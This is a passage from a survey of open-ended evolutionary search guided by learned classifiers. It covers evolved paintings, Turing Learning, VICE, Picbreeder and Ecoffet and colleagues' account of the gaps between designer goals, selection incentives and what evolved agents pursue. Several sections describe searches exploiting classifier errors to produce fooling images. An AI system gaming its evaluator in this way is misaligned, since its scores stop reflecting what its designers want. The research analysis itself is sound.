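About a quarter of the images in the first round passed, compared with about 1% in the second. The first classifier's only negatives were random images, so almost anything that selection produced was unfamiliar to it. After the second round, the pass rate rose and fell without a clear trend. Correia and colleagues explain that each round added too few images to make the task much harder, and that training is partly random, so two classifiers trained on the same data can differ in how easy they are to pass.

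Some of the problems from the toy example also appeared in practice. Images from the eighth round resembled styles from earlier rounds. The program had kept all its negative examples, but the classifier could not fully separate them from the positive ones even in training, so some old styles remained acceptable. Star-like shapes kept returning through at least the tenth round. In the fifth round, every accepted image contained patterns of noise. A search might produce such images if the classifier relied on roughness, but the study doesn't show that this was the reason.

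The wanted class also shrank. Whenever the classifier mistook an artwork for an evolved image, the program removed the artwork and retrained the classifier, until no such mistakes remained. The researchers reasoned that the program had already explored the styles of these works. As a result, many purely black-and-white works disappeared from the wanted set, and such images stopped evolving from the eleventh round on. If a program keeps removing the examples its classifier gets wrong, the classifier will eventually perform well on whatever is left, so its accuracy becomes a poorer and poorer measure of success at the original goal.

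Correia and colleagues thought the thirteenth round produced more detailed and surprising images than the earlier ones, some unlike anything they had bred by hand. They also found the first round's images so similar to hand-bred ones that one of the researchers asked why the chapter included "user-guided images". Both judgements come from the people who built the system. They could have separated the effect of retraining from that of running more searches by also running 13 rounds with the first classifier and asking outsiders to compare the two collections.

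### Classifiers that evolve with their targets

In the painting experiments, the classifier changed only between rounds. In *Turing learning*, Li, Gauci and Groß (2016) evolved the classifiers together with the candidates to infer a robot swarm's rules of behavior from the robots' movements.

Each simulated robot had two wheels and a sensor that detected whether another robot was straight ahead. Four numbers therefore described its behaviour: the speeds of the left and right wheels with and without a robot in view. With the right numbers, the robots gather in a cluster. Li and colleagues put one replica among ten real members of the swarm and had it follow a candidate set of numbers, which they call a model. Small neural networks then used ten seconds of each robot's speed and turning to classify it as real or replica.

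One population contained 100 models and the other 100 classifiers. In each generation:

- a model's fitness was the share of classifiers that took its replica for a real robot;
- a classifier's fitness was the average of its success rates on real robots and on replicas.

After 1,000 generations, the errors in the four wheel speeds, averaged over 30 runs, were 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 and 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the researchers built whole swarms from the 30 resulting models, all of the swarms gathered, and none differed significantly from the original swarm in how tightly it gathered.

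A search using a fixed fitness function, the squared difference between the replica's movements and those of the real robots, got the left wheel's speeds wrong even with the same number of evaluations as the classifier-based search. A real robot's left wheel turns at −0.7 when the robot sees nothing, which is 91.2% of the time, and at 1.0 when it sees another robot. The program has no data on what a robot sees at any moment, so the smallest expected error comes from always using the average, 0.912 × (−0.7) + 0.088 × 1.0 = −0.55. The search found about −0.54 for both cases. A robot with that setting never spins on the spot as the real ones do, so a classifier can tell them apart.

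Forgetting showed up clearly in the classifiers. Li and colleagues tested them afterwards on 14,641 models spread evenly over the possible wheel speeds. The fittest classifier in each generation improved for about five generations, then got worse and fluctuated between 62% and 80% accuracy. The most accurate classifier in the population, which was usually a different one, reached more than 95%. Li and colleagues explain that the models soon became very similar, so selection favoured classifiers that specialised in that small group. Also testing classifiers on models from earlier generations would favour more general ones, but it would require more evaluations.

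### The learner's own states as negatives

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar loop in reinforcement learning. Its method, VICE, starts with examples of success, such as images of an object in the right place. In each cycle, VICE lets the agent act, trains a classifier to tell the examples from the states the agent has just reached, and updates the agent using the classifier's output as reward.

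The researchers compared VICE with a classifier that they trained once, using states from a randomly acting agent as the negatives. They also trained an agent with a true signal of whether it had reached the goal. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version that rewards success at every step.

| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
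|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a goal | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The goal for the four-legged robot was 3 metres from its start, so with the fixed classifier the robot made almost no progress. The runs in the maze varied too much to show a clear difference, but the gap was large in the other two tasks. As in the first round with the paintings, a classifier trained with only random behaviour as negatives was unreliable on anything better. VICE even beat the true signal in two tasks, probably because a reward that is zero outside the goal gives an agent little guidance on how to reach it.

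VICE also labels the agent's successes as negatives. To limit the damage, the classifier's output has the form

*D* = *p*/(*p* + *π*),

where *π* is the known probability that the agent takes the action in question and *p* is a learned estimate of how well the state and action fit the examples. If the agent takes a good action more often, *π* rises and *D* falls, but *p* need not change. The program can thus separate "the agent does this often" from "this is wrong". Evolutionary search usually has no such formula for how likely it is to produce a given candidate, so it can't make the same correction directly.

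### What adversarial training promises

Generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, resemble Turing Learning in that they train an image-making network against a classifier. Li and colleagues say that the two methods rest on essentially the same idea, developed independently. The main difference is that adversarial networks learn by gradient descent, while Turing Learning uses evolution.

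Suppose boats make up 2% of the real pictures and 4% of the generated ones. Given equal numbers of both, the best possible classifier gives a boat a probability of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.04), or one-third, of being real. This is a low reward, so the generator learns to make fewer boats. If trees make up 2% of the real pictures and only 1% of the generated ones, a tree gets two-thirds, and trees become more common. This pressure should stop only when every kind of picture has the same share in both sets, at which point the classifier outputs one-half for everything.

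At equilibrium, the generator reproduces the variety of the data in the right proportions, provided that the classifier is always the best possible one and the generator can produce everything in the data. In practice, each network gets only a little training before the other changes, and the two can keep adapting to each other in a cycle, like the rules in the toy case.

Even if training reached the equilibrium, the search would not be open-ended. The ideal classifier gives the lowest possible score to any kind of picture missing from the data, however good it is, because any such picture must have come from the generator. Once the generator matches the data, no change would improve its score. Turing Learning has the same end point, which its designers want because they are trying to copy an existing swarm.

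The painting experiments produced new styles partly because their classifiers were far from ideal. Machado and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on two sets must assign every image to one of them, even an image that resembles neither. When it classifies such an image as a painting, the search explores a new style until the next retraining corrects the error. They say the process ends when either the search can't find any more images that the classifier accepts or the classifier can't tell the evolved images from the paintings. With a better classifier, the process would reach one of these endings sooner.

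Removing the fixed paintings would avoid both endings, but Machado and colleagues quote a warning by Todd and Werner that a system in which humans don't influence the critics can develop "its own unconstrained aesthetics".

### Discounting improbable candidates

Retraining corrects errors after the search has found them. A density model, which estimates how probable an input is, could lower the score of a strange candidate the first time it appears. One way to combine the two is

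fitness = log *p*(wanted|*x*) + *λ* log *p*(*x*),

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. In the earlier example, with wanted items distributed as N(1,1) and the rest as N(−1,1), the classifier's score alone pushed *x* outwards without limit. With a *λ* of 0.01, the best value of *x* is about 2.5. It falls to 1.6 with a *λ* of 0.1 and to exactly 1, the most typical wanted item, with a *λ* of 1. Even a weak penalty stops the runaway, and it would also hold back the irrelevant feature that the classifier allowed to drift.

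The penalty directly reduces variety because it applies both to meaningless patterns and to good ideas missing from the data, since both are improbable. Maximising density also favours bland results. If 100 independent features each follow N(0,1), a typical item is about 10 units from the centre, but the single most probable item has the average value on every feature. A search that fully maximised density would keep returning the average leaf. Rejecting only items below a minimum density would avoid this, since all the ordinary leaves would then count equally.

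Density models also make errors. A model that predicts each pixel from its neighbours would predict nearly all of a dotted white canvas from the *SPOOK* experiment of 2026 accurately, so it might assign the canvas a higher probability than a real photograph, even though the two look nothing alike. A search guided by the combined score could then exploit errors in both the classifier and the density model.

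### Restricting the encoding

Another option is an encoding that can't produce the errors, much as DeLeNoX's rules kept out static. This needs no extra model and doesn't affect the classifier.

In Turing Learning, Li and colleagues evolved models with four wheel speeds, as well as neural networks with 7, 23 or 47 adjustable weights that could in principle follow many other rules. Networks of all three sizes recovered the swarm's behaviour reasonably well, but the larger ones did worse, probably because the search had more possibilities to cover. The models with four wheel speeds worked best because the researchers already knew what kind of rule the robots followed.

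When the targets of a search are unknown, nobody can be sure that the encoding includes them, and the search can't find anything the encoding excludes. Even a permissive encoding doesn't guarantee variety. Correia and colleagues note that their expressions can represent any image in theory, since a long enough formula could set each pixel separately. In practice, programs that evolve such expressions mostly make abstract, mathematical-looking pictures, and each program has a recognisable style. Changing the encoding changes that style and also which of the classifier's errors the search can reach.

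### Accepting everything above a threshold

A program could let every candidate that meets a minimal criterion reproduce, instead of selecting for the highest score. With a threshold of 0.8, an image that scores 0.99 gets no more offspring than one that scores 0.81. The idea came from novelty search, where Lehman and Stanley proposed it in 2010 for cases like the unenclosed maze, in which the program could require a robot to stay inside before considering its novelty.

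In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley varied the threshold in an artificial world called Chromaria. Its creatures are coloured shapes, each controlled by a neural network. To reproduce, a creature must move to ground whose colours match its body and settle there. Its body then becomes part of the ground, so each success can create a place for different creatures. The program keeps up to 100 successful parents, which take turns reproducing, and doesn't rank them.

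Each run of the world lasted 350,000 reproductions and took five to seven days. The researchers sorted the creatures' colours into 216 bins to measure variety.

| Match required | Runs | Colour bins filled during the run | Separate colour groups at one time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | 1.3 |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | 8.6 |
| None | 10 | 216 | 12.2 |

At the 95% threshold, the world hardly changed, because few creatures that differed from their parents could find a match. The two looser thresholds gave far more variety, and the creatures' success rates at settling roughly doubled during the runs. Without a criterion, every creature had an offspring. The creatures filled every colour bin, but they gradually lost the ability to settle, and all ten runs ended in stagnation. A measure of variety can therefore be misleading on its own, since counting bins would have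 ranked this world level with the one at 75%.

The best threshold in Chromaria may not suit other worlds, and Chromaria's criterion is a fixed formula for matching colours. A threshold on a trained classifier's score would admit fooling images as well as real leaves. If fooling images far outnumber real leaves among the images that score above 0.8, random mutation will lead mostly to fooling images, even without pressure for higher scores. A stricter threshold might exclude some, but it would also exclude unusual leaves. A minimal criterion therefore removes the pressure to exaggerate but doesn't correct the classifier's errors.

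It also doesn't help a search get started. Soros and colleagues began each run with a creature that could already settle, taken from an earlier search. *Breaking the Mould* selected by score alone until more than 15 of the 100 images in a generation passed the classifier, then by both score and novelty. If fewer than five passed, it went back to score alone. In earlier tests, novelty by itself had rarely led to suitable images.

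### Asking people again

Fresh human labels address the weakness of labelling everything the search makes as negative. A person can mark a good evolved image as good, so the classifier has to learn something other than whether the search made the image. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) does this for robots by combining VICE with active queries, which prompt a person to label some of the states the robot has reached. It also removes VICE's requirement that each example of success include the action taken, which is unnatural to ask of a user.

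At two seconds per image, labelling everything that the classifier accepted in the first round of *Breaking the Mould* would have taken about 21 hours. Labelling only the highest-scoring images takes much less time and finds the errors that the search is currently exploiting. But it never finds good images that the classifier has wrongly rejected, which are the most likely to add variety. Some low-scoring images, chosen at random, should therefore be labelled too, even though most of them will be bad.

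Old labels can also go out of date. If a person tires of butterflies, an early label that marked one as good still makes the classifier score them highly. Discarding old labels would help the classifier match the person's current taste, but it would also remove the person's rejections of fooling images, which the classifier still needs. To avoid this, a program could have the person label separately whether a picture shows a butterfly and whether they want to see more butterflies, and let only the second label expire.

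## Whether a learned evaluator limits open-endedness, and what it can control

Even a classifier that no search could fool might be a poor guide for open-ended search. If candidates are rewarded for resembling a goal, the search may discard the ones that would lead to it, and a fixed model may run out of differences to reward. Control is a separate problem, because someone can choose the evaluator without determining what the search will make.

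### Ancestors that look like something else

The argument against likeness rewards has three steps:

1. A likeness reward gives the most offspring to the candidates that most resemble the goal.
2. The ancestors of a remarkable result seldom resemble it.
3. A likeness reward therefore discards the ancestors that a remarkable result needs.

Researchers call these ancestors stepping stones. Picbreeder's family trees support the second step. The Skull, one of the site's best-known images, descends from images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A car has a face, an eye and a frog among its ancestors, according to *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*. A user trying to breed a car would have had little reason to keep the frog.

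The second step is weaker for modest goals, since the parents of a slightly faster robot are usually fast too. The step also depends on how the evaluator measures resemblance. In the hard maze, rewarding straight-line closeness to the goal led robots into dead ends, but rewarding closeness measured along the corridors would have led them toward the goal. The argument therefore needs a test on a goal whose stepping stones are known.

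### Six old images as new targets

Woolley and Stanley took six images that Picbreeder users had evolved and made them the targets of an automated search. They kept Picbreeder's encoding and breeding algorithm, NEAT, but raised the population from 15 to 150. They ran the search 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

The program compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of every pixel and on the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A difference of size *x* in one of these features counted as 1 − *e*^(−5*x*). If *E* is the average over all the features, then

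fitness = 1 − *E*².

A perfect copy scores 1, and any score above 0.75 counted as a success. The table gives averages for the successful runs, with the figures for the original Picbreeder image in brackets.

| Target | Successful runs, of 20 | Nodes | Connections | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) | 3,774 (1) |
| Crescent | 11 | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) | 3,500 (12) |
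| Eye | 1 | 18 (10) | 24 (16) | 4,840 (12) |
| Warp | 0 | – (9) | – (12) | – (5) |
| Butterfly | 0 | – (25) | – (75) | – (90) |
| Skull | 0 | – (23) | – (57) | – (74) |

A run could try 4.5 million images without finding the Skull, which Picbreeder users reached in 74 generations of 15 images, or about 1,100 images. That comparison overstates Picbreeder's efficiency, because it counts only the lineage that happened to produce a skull. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again on purpose. They argue that Picbreeder should get credit for regularly producing interesting images, not for being able to produce any particular one.

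The algorithm and encoding can make these images, because they have made them before. The fitness function also worked in an easier test, in which the researchers supplied the right network for the simple pattern and let the search adjust only its five connection weights. In that test, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, in 353 generations on average.

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would make matters worse, since it would score the crescent and the dish even lower. This argument applies to any measure that gives a high score only to images that look like the finished skull. A learned evaluator might also reward some of the earlier images. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* reports that the Skull's ancestors became symmetrical first, then acquired something like eyes and a mouth, and only later looked like a skull. A trained network might well give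 a crude face a higher score than a crescent, even if few of the face's pixels match the skull's.

The formula also gives little credit for early progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, a feature off by 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.92 and one off by 1 gets 0.99, so an image that is half wrong everywhere scores only slightly better than one that is completely wrong. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against matching pixels than against likeness rewards in general.

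*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) concludes more narrowly from the same result that searching for an objective may miss opportunities when used on its own. The Innovation Engine is consistent with this conclusion because its archive can keep the best frog image until one of its offspring looks like a car.

### The same picture from a different network

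Even the successful runs produced larger networks than the originals, with up to four or five times as many connections. Woolley and Stanley think that a search for a target improves the picture piece by piece, adding a little structure each time, instead of first finding a principle such as symmetry that organises the whole.

Part of the extra size may instead have arisen because the automated runs tended towards a similar size whatever they were copying. The 60 final networks that Woolley and Stanley show have 12 to 27 nodes and 15 to 34 connections, with little difference between targets. They are far larger than the simple pattern needs, but have fewer connections than the original Butterfly and Skull had.

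How a network is organised matters more than its size if evolution is to build on it. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, explain this with the V-shaped function |*x*|. Two small networks could draw the same V as follows:

- first network: *y* = *k* × [max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)];
- second network: *y* = *a* × max(0, *x*) + *b* × max(0, −*x*).

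If *k*, *a* and *b* are all 1, the two networks produce identical outputs. A mutation that raises *k* to 1.5 makes the first network's V steeper but keeps it symmetrical. Raising *a* to 1.5 makes the second network's V lopsided, and restoring the symmetry would require a matching change in *b*. An evaluator that scores only the picture gives the two networks the same fitness, although the first has much better offspring.

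*Questioning Representational Optimism* describes the same contrast in the Skull. The researchers converted its evolved network into an equivalent one with regular layers. They then trained a second network with the same layout from random weights until it drew an almost identical skull. In the evolved network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the two sides become symmetrical only at the output.

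When the researchers changed one weight at a time, some changes to the evolved network opened the mouth or made one eye wink, while changes to the copy produced only meaningless distortions. They call the evolved organisation "unified" because it represents each regularity once, and "factored" because it keeps independent features apart. The contrast also appeared when they moved many weights at once in random directions.

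The researchers studied only three images in depth and judged for themselves which changes were meaningful. The two skull networks also differ in ways besides whether their makers had a target. Picbreeder's algorithm starts with tiny networks and adds parts, its users may favour images with promising offspring, and the copy was trained by gradient descent instead of mutation. The researchers suspect that the lack of a fixed objective matters most, partly because Woolley and Stanley's target-driven runs used NEAT and still produced oversized networks. They say the role of NEAT is not yet well understood.

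Later experiments suggest that a fixed target doesn't have to produce a disorganised network. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept an evolved network's wiring, reset its adjustable weights to random values and trained it on the picture. Its internal patterns became partly symmetrical. Removing near-duplicate nodes from an ordinary trained network also helped, but only at certain depths. Do and colleagues measured organisation by changing each weight and having a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the object. A weight with hardly any effect would also pass that test, so the score doesn't directly show that a network can produce useful variations.

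Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead changed the training objective. They trained an autoencoder to reconstruct the activity inside a drawing network, and penalised the drawing network when the reconstruction was poor. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the penalty favours them. The resulting network drew almost the same butterfly as an ordinary network but had visibly more regular internal patterns. The method also helped a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, learn division in modular arithmetic, where whole numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On such tasks, networks often memorise the examples long before they can solve new ones. The fastest version needed about one-twelfth as many training steps as the usual method.

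Lehman and Stanley tested whether good organisation protects earlier knowledge. They repeatedly trained networks on part of a picture, first towards a variation and then back to the original. The evolved networks did substantially less damage to the part they were not being trained on, provided the variation suited their organisation. This supports the idea that evolved networks are easier to build on, although the changes came from gradient descent, not breeding.

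In an evolutionary search, selection can still favour good organisation indirectly, because a lineage spreads when its offspring keep being selected. This takes several generations and requires the evaluator to reward what the offspring can do. If the target is one exact picture of a skull with its mouth closed, a lineage that can produce open-mouthed skulls has no advantage, because every open mouth lowers the score.

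### How many differences a model can register

A novelty reward has no target, so it avoids the stepping-stone problem. But if a fixed model measures novelty, another argument applies:

1. A fixed model can tell apart only a finite number of kinds.
2. A novelty reward favours only kinds that are not yet in the archive.
3. A search that runs long enough therefore uses up everything the model would reward.

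The argument is clearest for a classifier with 1,000 labels. Once the search has filled every niche with an image that scores close to 1, further images can improve the archive only trivially.

For embeddings, the number of kinds can be enormous. Suppose an embedding consists of 512 numbers and has a length of at most 1, and a candidate counts as new if it is at least 0.5 away from everything in the archive. A standard volume calculation shows that the archive can hold at most 5⁵¹² entries, or about 10³⁵⁸, and can't be full before it holds 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴. The first premise is true, but no computer would ever fill such an archive.

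Real embeddings probably use only a small part of this space. Sheppard and colleagues cite research showing that the activity inside trained networks tends to lie near curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the layer itself. If the surface had ten dimensions and were roughly flat, then by the same calculation a full archive would hold between about 1,000 and 10 million entries. A large search could reach that size, since ASAL's search for a varied set of worlds tried 3.2 million.

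A search might then produce images unlike those the model learned from. These could still score as new, because the model would give them unusual embeddings, but many might mean nothing to a person. The greater practical danger is therefore that the remaining rewards are for noise, rather than that the rewards stop.

### What a model breeds without a target

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* offers some evidence on both arguments, because its version of Picbreeder has neither a target picture nor a changing model. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose which images to start from, which to breed and which to publish. Each archive came from 2,000 sessions of 20 generations each, and the researchers repeated each setting six times.

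They compared the archives with that of Picbreeder's users on four measures:

- object recall, or how close the archive comes to depicting each of 1,824 named objects, according to an embedding model;
- visual spread, or how large a region around each of 100 representative images is needed to take in the whole archive;
- caption spread, which is the same measure applied to captions written by Gemini;
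- tree balance, which is higher when the family tree branches evenly.

| Who chose | Object recall | Visual spread | Caption spread | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of selection steps random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| Random choice throughout | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
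| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

With the standard settings, the archives contained dozens of near-copies, including many fox-like and fishbone-like shapes. The low tree balance shows that Gemini kept selecting the same images. Adding random selection steps made the images more varied but barely changed this pattern, and more randomness made the images less recognisable. A newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse than 2.5 Pro.

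Giving Gemini personalities worked better. Before each session, the program added a short description of a taste to Gemini's instructions, such as a search for the dry red of terracotta. With only ten personalities, each tended to occupy its own part of the archive, and the terracotta one filled its part with almost identical red squares. With 1,000, the archive spread more widely, possibly because a session often had to start from an image that a different personality had produced.

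But busy, mostly grey patterns with no recognisable content made up 10% to 20% of the most varied archives. The researchers suspect that these are fooling images. The archive with 1,000 personalities had a wider caption spread than the human archive, although the researchers found the human one more diverse and evocative. Nobody outside the team judged the archives, and the researchers suggest a user study.

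In these experiments, removing the target was not enough to match Picbreeder. The 2,000 sessions were far too few to tell whether Gemini had run out of distinctions it could make. But foxes kept recurring even though Gemini can tell apart many more things than a fox and a fishbone, so its bias in selecting images limited the search well before its ability to distinguish them did.

### Two competing networks and a fixed critic

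If a fixed standard is the problem, one response is to let the standard change. Tokyo Tech News' *ELSI Researchers Use Biological Evolution to Inspire Machine Learning* (2019) describes an experiment by Nicholas Guttenberg, Nathaniel Virgo and Alexandra Penn in which an artist network makes images that are hard to copy and a forger network tries to copy them. As the forger improves, the artist has to develop a more complex style, much as rabbits evolve to run faster when foxes do.

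Competition keeps raising the standard, but the critic that measured how close the copy was to the original stayed the same throughout. It was VGG19, a network trained to classify natural images, and the researchers attribute the bird-like patterns in the results to it. The artist benefits only from differences that VGG19 detects, so it has an incentive to exaggerate them. The contest could go on indefinitely while the style remained tied to what one classifier had learned from photographs. Repeating the experiment with a different critic would show how much of the style depends on VGG19.

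Guttenberg and colleagues distinguish between getting endlessly better at one thing and moving on to another. A system might keep getting better at making pictures of cats forever, or it might switch to making music. In ordinary artificial evolution, it can switch only if the programmer has built a world in which music can exist. The evaluator is therefore not the only limit, because a search that evolves pictures won't produce a tune even if its fitness function would reward one.

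They hope neural networks can overcome this because networks can form abstractions, so a population of them might invent new problems for one another. They also point out that the artificial languages invented by cooperating programs have so far been tied to the tasks the programs had to solve. The artist and forger are similarly limited, since their contest is always about copying images.

### Open-ended for whom

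Stanley and colleagues suspected that innovation always depends on a point of view. If so, whether a fixed evaluator ends the search depends on who is watching. For example, if a program prints the next whole number every second, an observer who compares only the digits will always see something new, but a person who understands the rule will soon lose interest.

On this view, a finite evaluator can be enough, because a search only has to keep producing new things for longer than its users stay interested. That might be possible if the evaluator draws the same distinctions they do. But that match is hard to maintain with a fixed model, because people tire of familiar kinds of picture and learn to see differences they had missed before, while the model's scores stay the same.

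Relating open-endedness to human observers also excludes some systems that might otherwise qualify. Guttenberg and colleagues ask whether people could recognise the inventions of a system that had moved far from its starting material. Perhaps only an inhabitant of such a system could appreciate them. A scientist studying evolution might still call the system open-ended, but it would be of no use to an artist who wanted new pictures.

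A more radical position is that no fixed measure can capture open-endedness. Such a measure defines in advance what counts as new, so it might miss something that an inventive search produces. ASAL's open-endedness score has this weakness in principle, since it counts only the changes that its vision model detects. The Picbreeder experiment illustrates a simpler problem. Random choice scored best on tree balance, and an archive full of unreadable patterns had the widest caption spread. All these measures can still be informative when a researcher uses several and looks at the results. They are much less safe as fitness functions, because selection would favor the cases in which they fail.

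### Between the wish and the behaviour

A search is harder to control when it evolves agents that can learn, because their behaviour may change after selection ends. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three levels at which such a search can go wrong. They illustrate these levels by treating biological evolution as though someone had wanted it to produce beneficial intelligence.

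| Level | Meaning | In biological evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | what the designer wants, including safety | beneficial intelligence, by assumption |
| Explicit incentives | what selection actually rewards | survival and reproduction |
| Agent incentives | what the evolved agents pursue | food, sex and many other things |

A learned evaluator belongs to the second level. Classifier exploitation is a gap between the first two levels, since the score rewards something the designer didn't want. Correcting the classifier can narrow this gap, but another can remain between the second and third levels. For instance, hunger helped our ancestors survive but now contributes to obesity where food is plentiful.

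The reason is that fitness depends on what an agent does during the search, not on why it does it. Suppose a simulated world contains only green food. One agent pursues food and another pursues anything green. They take the same path to the same meals, so they get the same score in every generation:

fitness = *s*(behaviour in the green-food world).

No improvement to *s* can distinguish them, because the input is identical. If someone later adds green poison, the first agent avoids it and the second eats it. The two skull networks likewise had equal outputs but responded differently to change. Testing the agents in a world with blue food would reveal the difference, but a designer has to think of that test or use a search that varies its worlds widely enough to include it.

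The fitness function in an ordinary search usually measures the goal fairly directly, such as accuracy for a classifier. Open-ended search is more difficult because the designer chooses incentives and hopes that something desirable will emerge. Intelligence, for example, evolved under the rule "survive and reproduce," which doesn't mention it. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules without choosing the products.

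They also argue that a gap between incentives and behaviour can be good. People use birth control, make art and care about justice, none of which evolution selected for directly. An intelligence that pursued only reproduction would have left out most of what people value. This is a reason not to assume that every departure from the fitness function is a failure. But evolution also produced parasites, and the argument doesn't help a designer predict which departures will be good.

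### Foxes and killer bees

Breeding and ecology offer some evidence about how well people can direct the products of evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the breeding of foxes for tameness, which took only about 30 generations, and the domestication of wolves. Their examples of failure are "killer bees", which came from an attempt to increase honey production, and the cane toads released in Australia. The toads did great ecological damage and had no effect on the problem they were meant to solve.

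The fox breeders decided which animals reproduced in every generation. Once the bees and toads were living wild, the original purpose no longer affected which of them had offspring. A learned evaluator has the same control as the fox breeders as long as it selects every parent. In an artificial world where creatures reproduce by surviving, a classifier that only rates them from outside does not control which ones reproduce.

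The fox experiment is less encouraging about open-endedness. The breeders took an animal that evolution had already produced and pushed it in one direction. This shows that people can adapt the products of an open-ended process, but not that they can steer the process while it is still producing new things. In the Picbreeder experiment with ten personalities, the terracotta instruction controlled colour very reliably but produced a large collection of red squares, which suggests how control and open-endedness can conflict.

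Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable an open-ended search is by running one search for a fixed time, copying its state, and continuing from each copy with different random numbers. If the copies end up with similar kinds of creatures, the starting conditions allow some control over the outcome, but they allow little if the copies diverge completely. A researcher could then change the evaluator and see whether the outcomes shift in a consistent direction.

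### Wanted and unwanted niches

Ecoffet and colleagues also propose guiding open-ended evolution with models of human preferences, which had already worked as rewards in reinforcement learning. A person can't inspect every candidate but can train a model to do so. The 2023 work on quality-diversity search with human feedback is close to this proposal, but it tested usefulness and variety, not whether human feedback keeps a search away from harmful results.

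A preference model is least reliable as a fitness signal when the search finds something new, which is what an open-ended search is supposed to do. The model learns from people's comparisons, and people can compare only candidates they have seen. New comparisons can correct the model, but only after the search has produced the new candidate.

For some dangers, it is too late to intervene after the search has discovered a result. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore propose a benchmark that forbids discovering certain results at all. It uses the Innovation Engine's archive and lists some classes as wanted and others as unwanted. The search can choose which niches supply parents, and must reach high scores in the wanted niches without ever producing a high-scoring image in an unwanted one. In a simpler version, novelty search must find as many robot behaviours as possible without ever trying a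 robot that crashes into a wall.

Preventing a search from ever producing an unwanted image is hard because the risk accumulates with each new image. If each image has a one in 1,000 chance of landing in an unwanted niche, the chance that none of 1,000 images does so is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The evolved 3D objects took 250,000 evaluations per run. For a 95% chance of no unwanted result over that many evaluations, the risk per image would have to be about one in five million. Discarding unwanted images afterwards doesn't help, because producing one already counts as a failure.

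The search must therefore predict from the parents what the offspring will be. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using the relationships between classes. If the unwanted class were "rifle", for example, the search could avoid breeding from long, thin objects with handles. Avoiding every neighbour of an unwanted class makes the search safer but removes some of its stepping stones. The best route to a wanted class may run through the avoided objects, as the route to the parachute ran through the umbrella.

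A fixed classifier also determines what counts as unwanted in this benchmark. A meaningless pattern that scores highly as a rifle would count as a failure, while a recognisable rifle with a low score would pass. Human judges could correct both errors in the final results, but not during parent selection. If a search invented a new kind of thing, it would be on neither list, so the benchmark would provide no way to judge whether the search should have made it.
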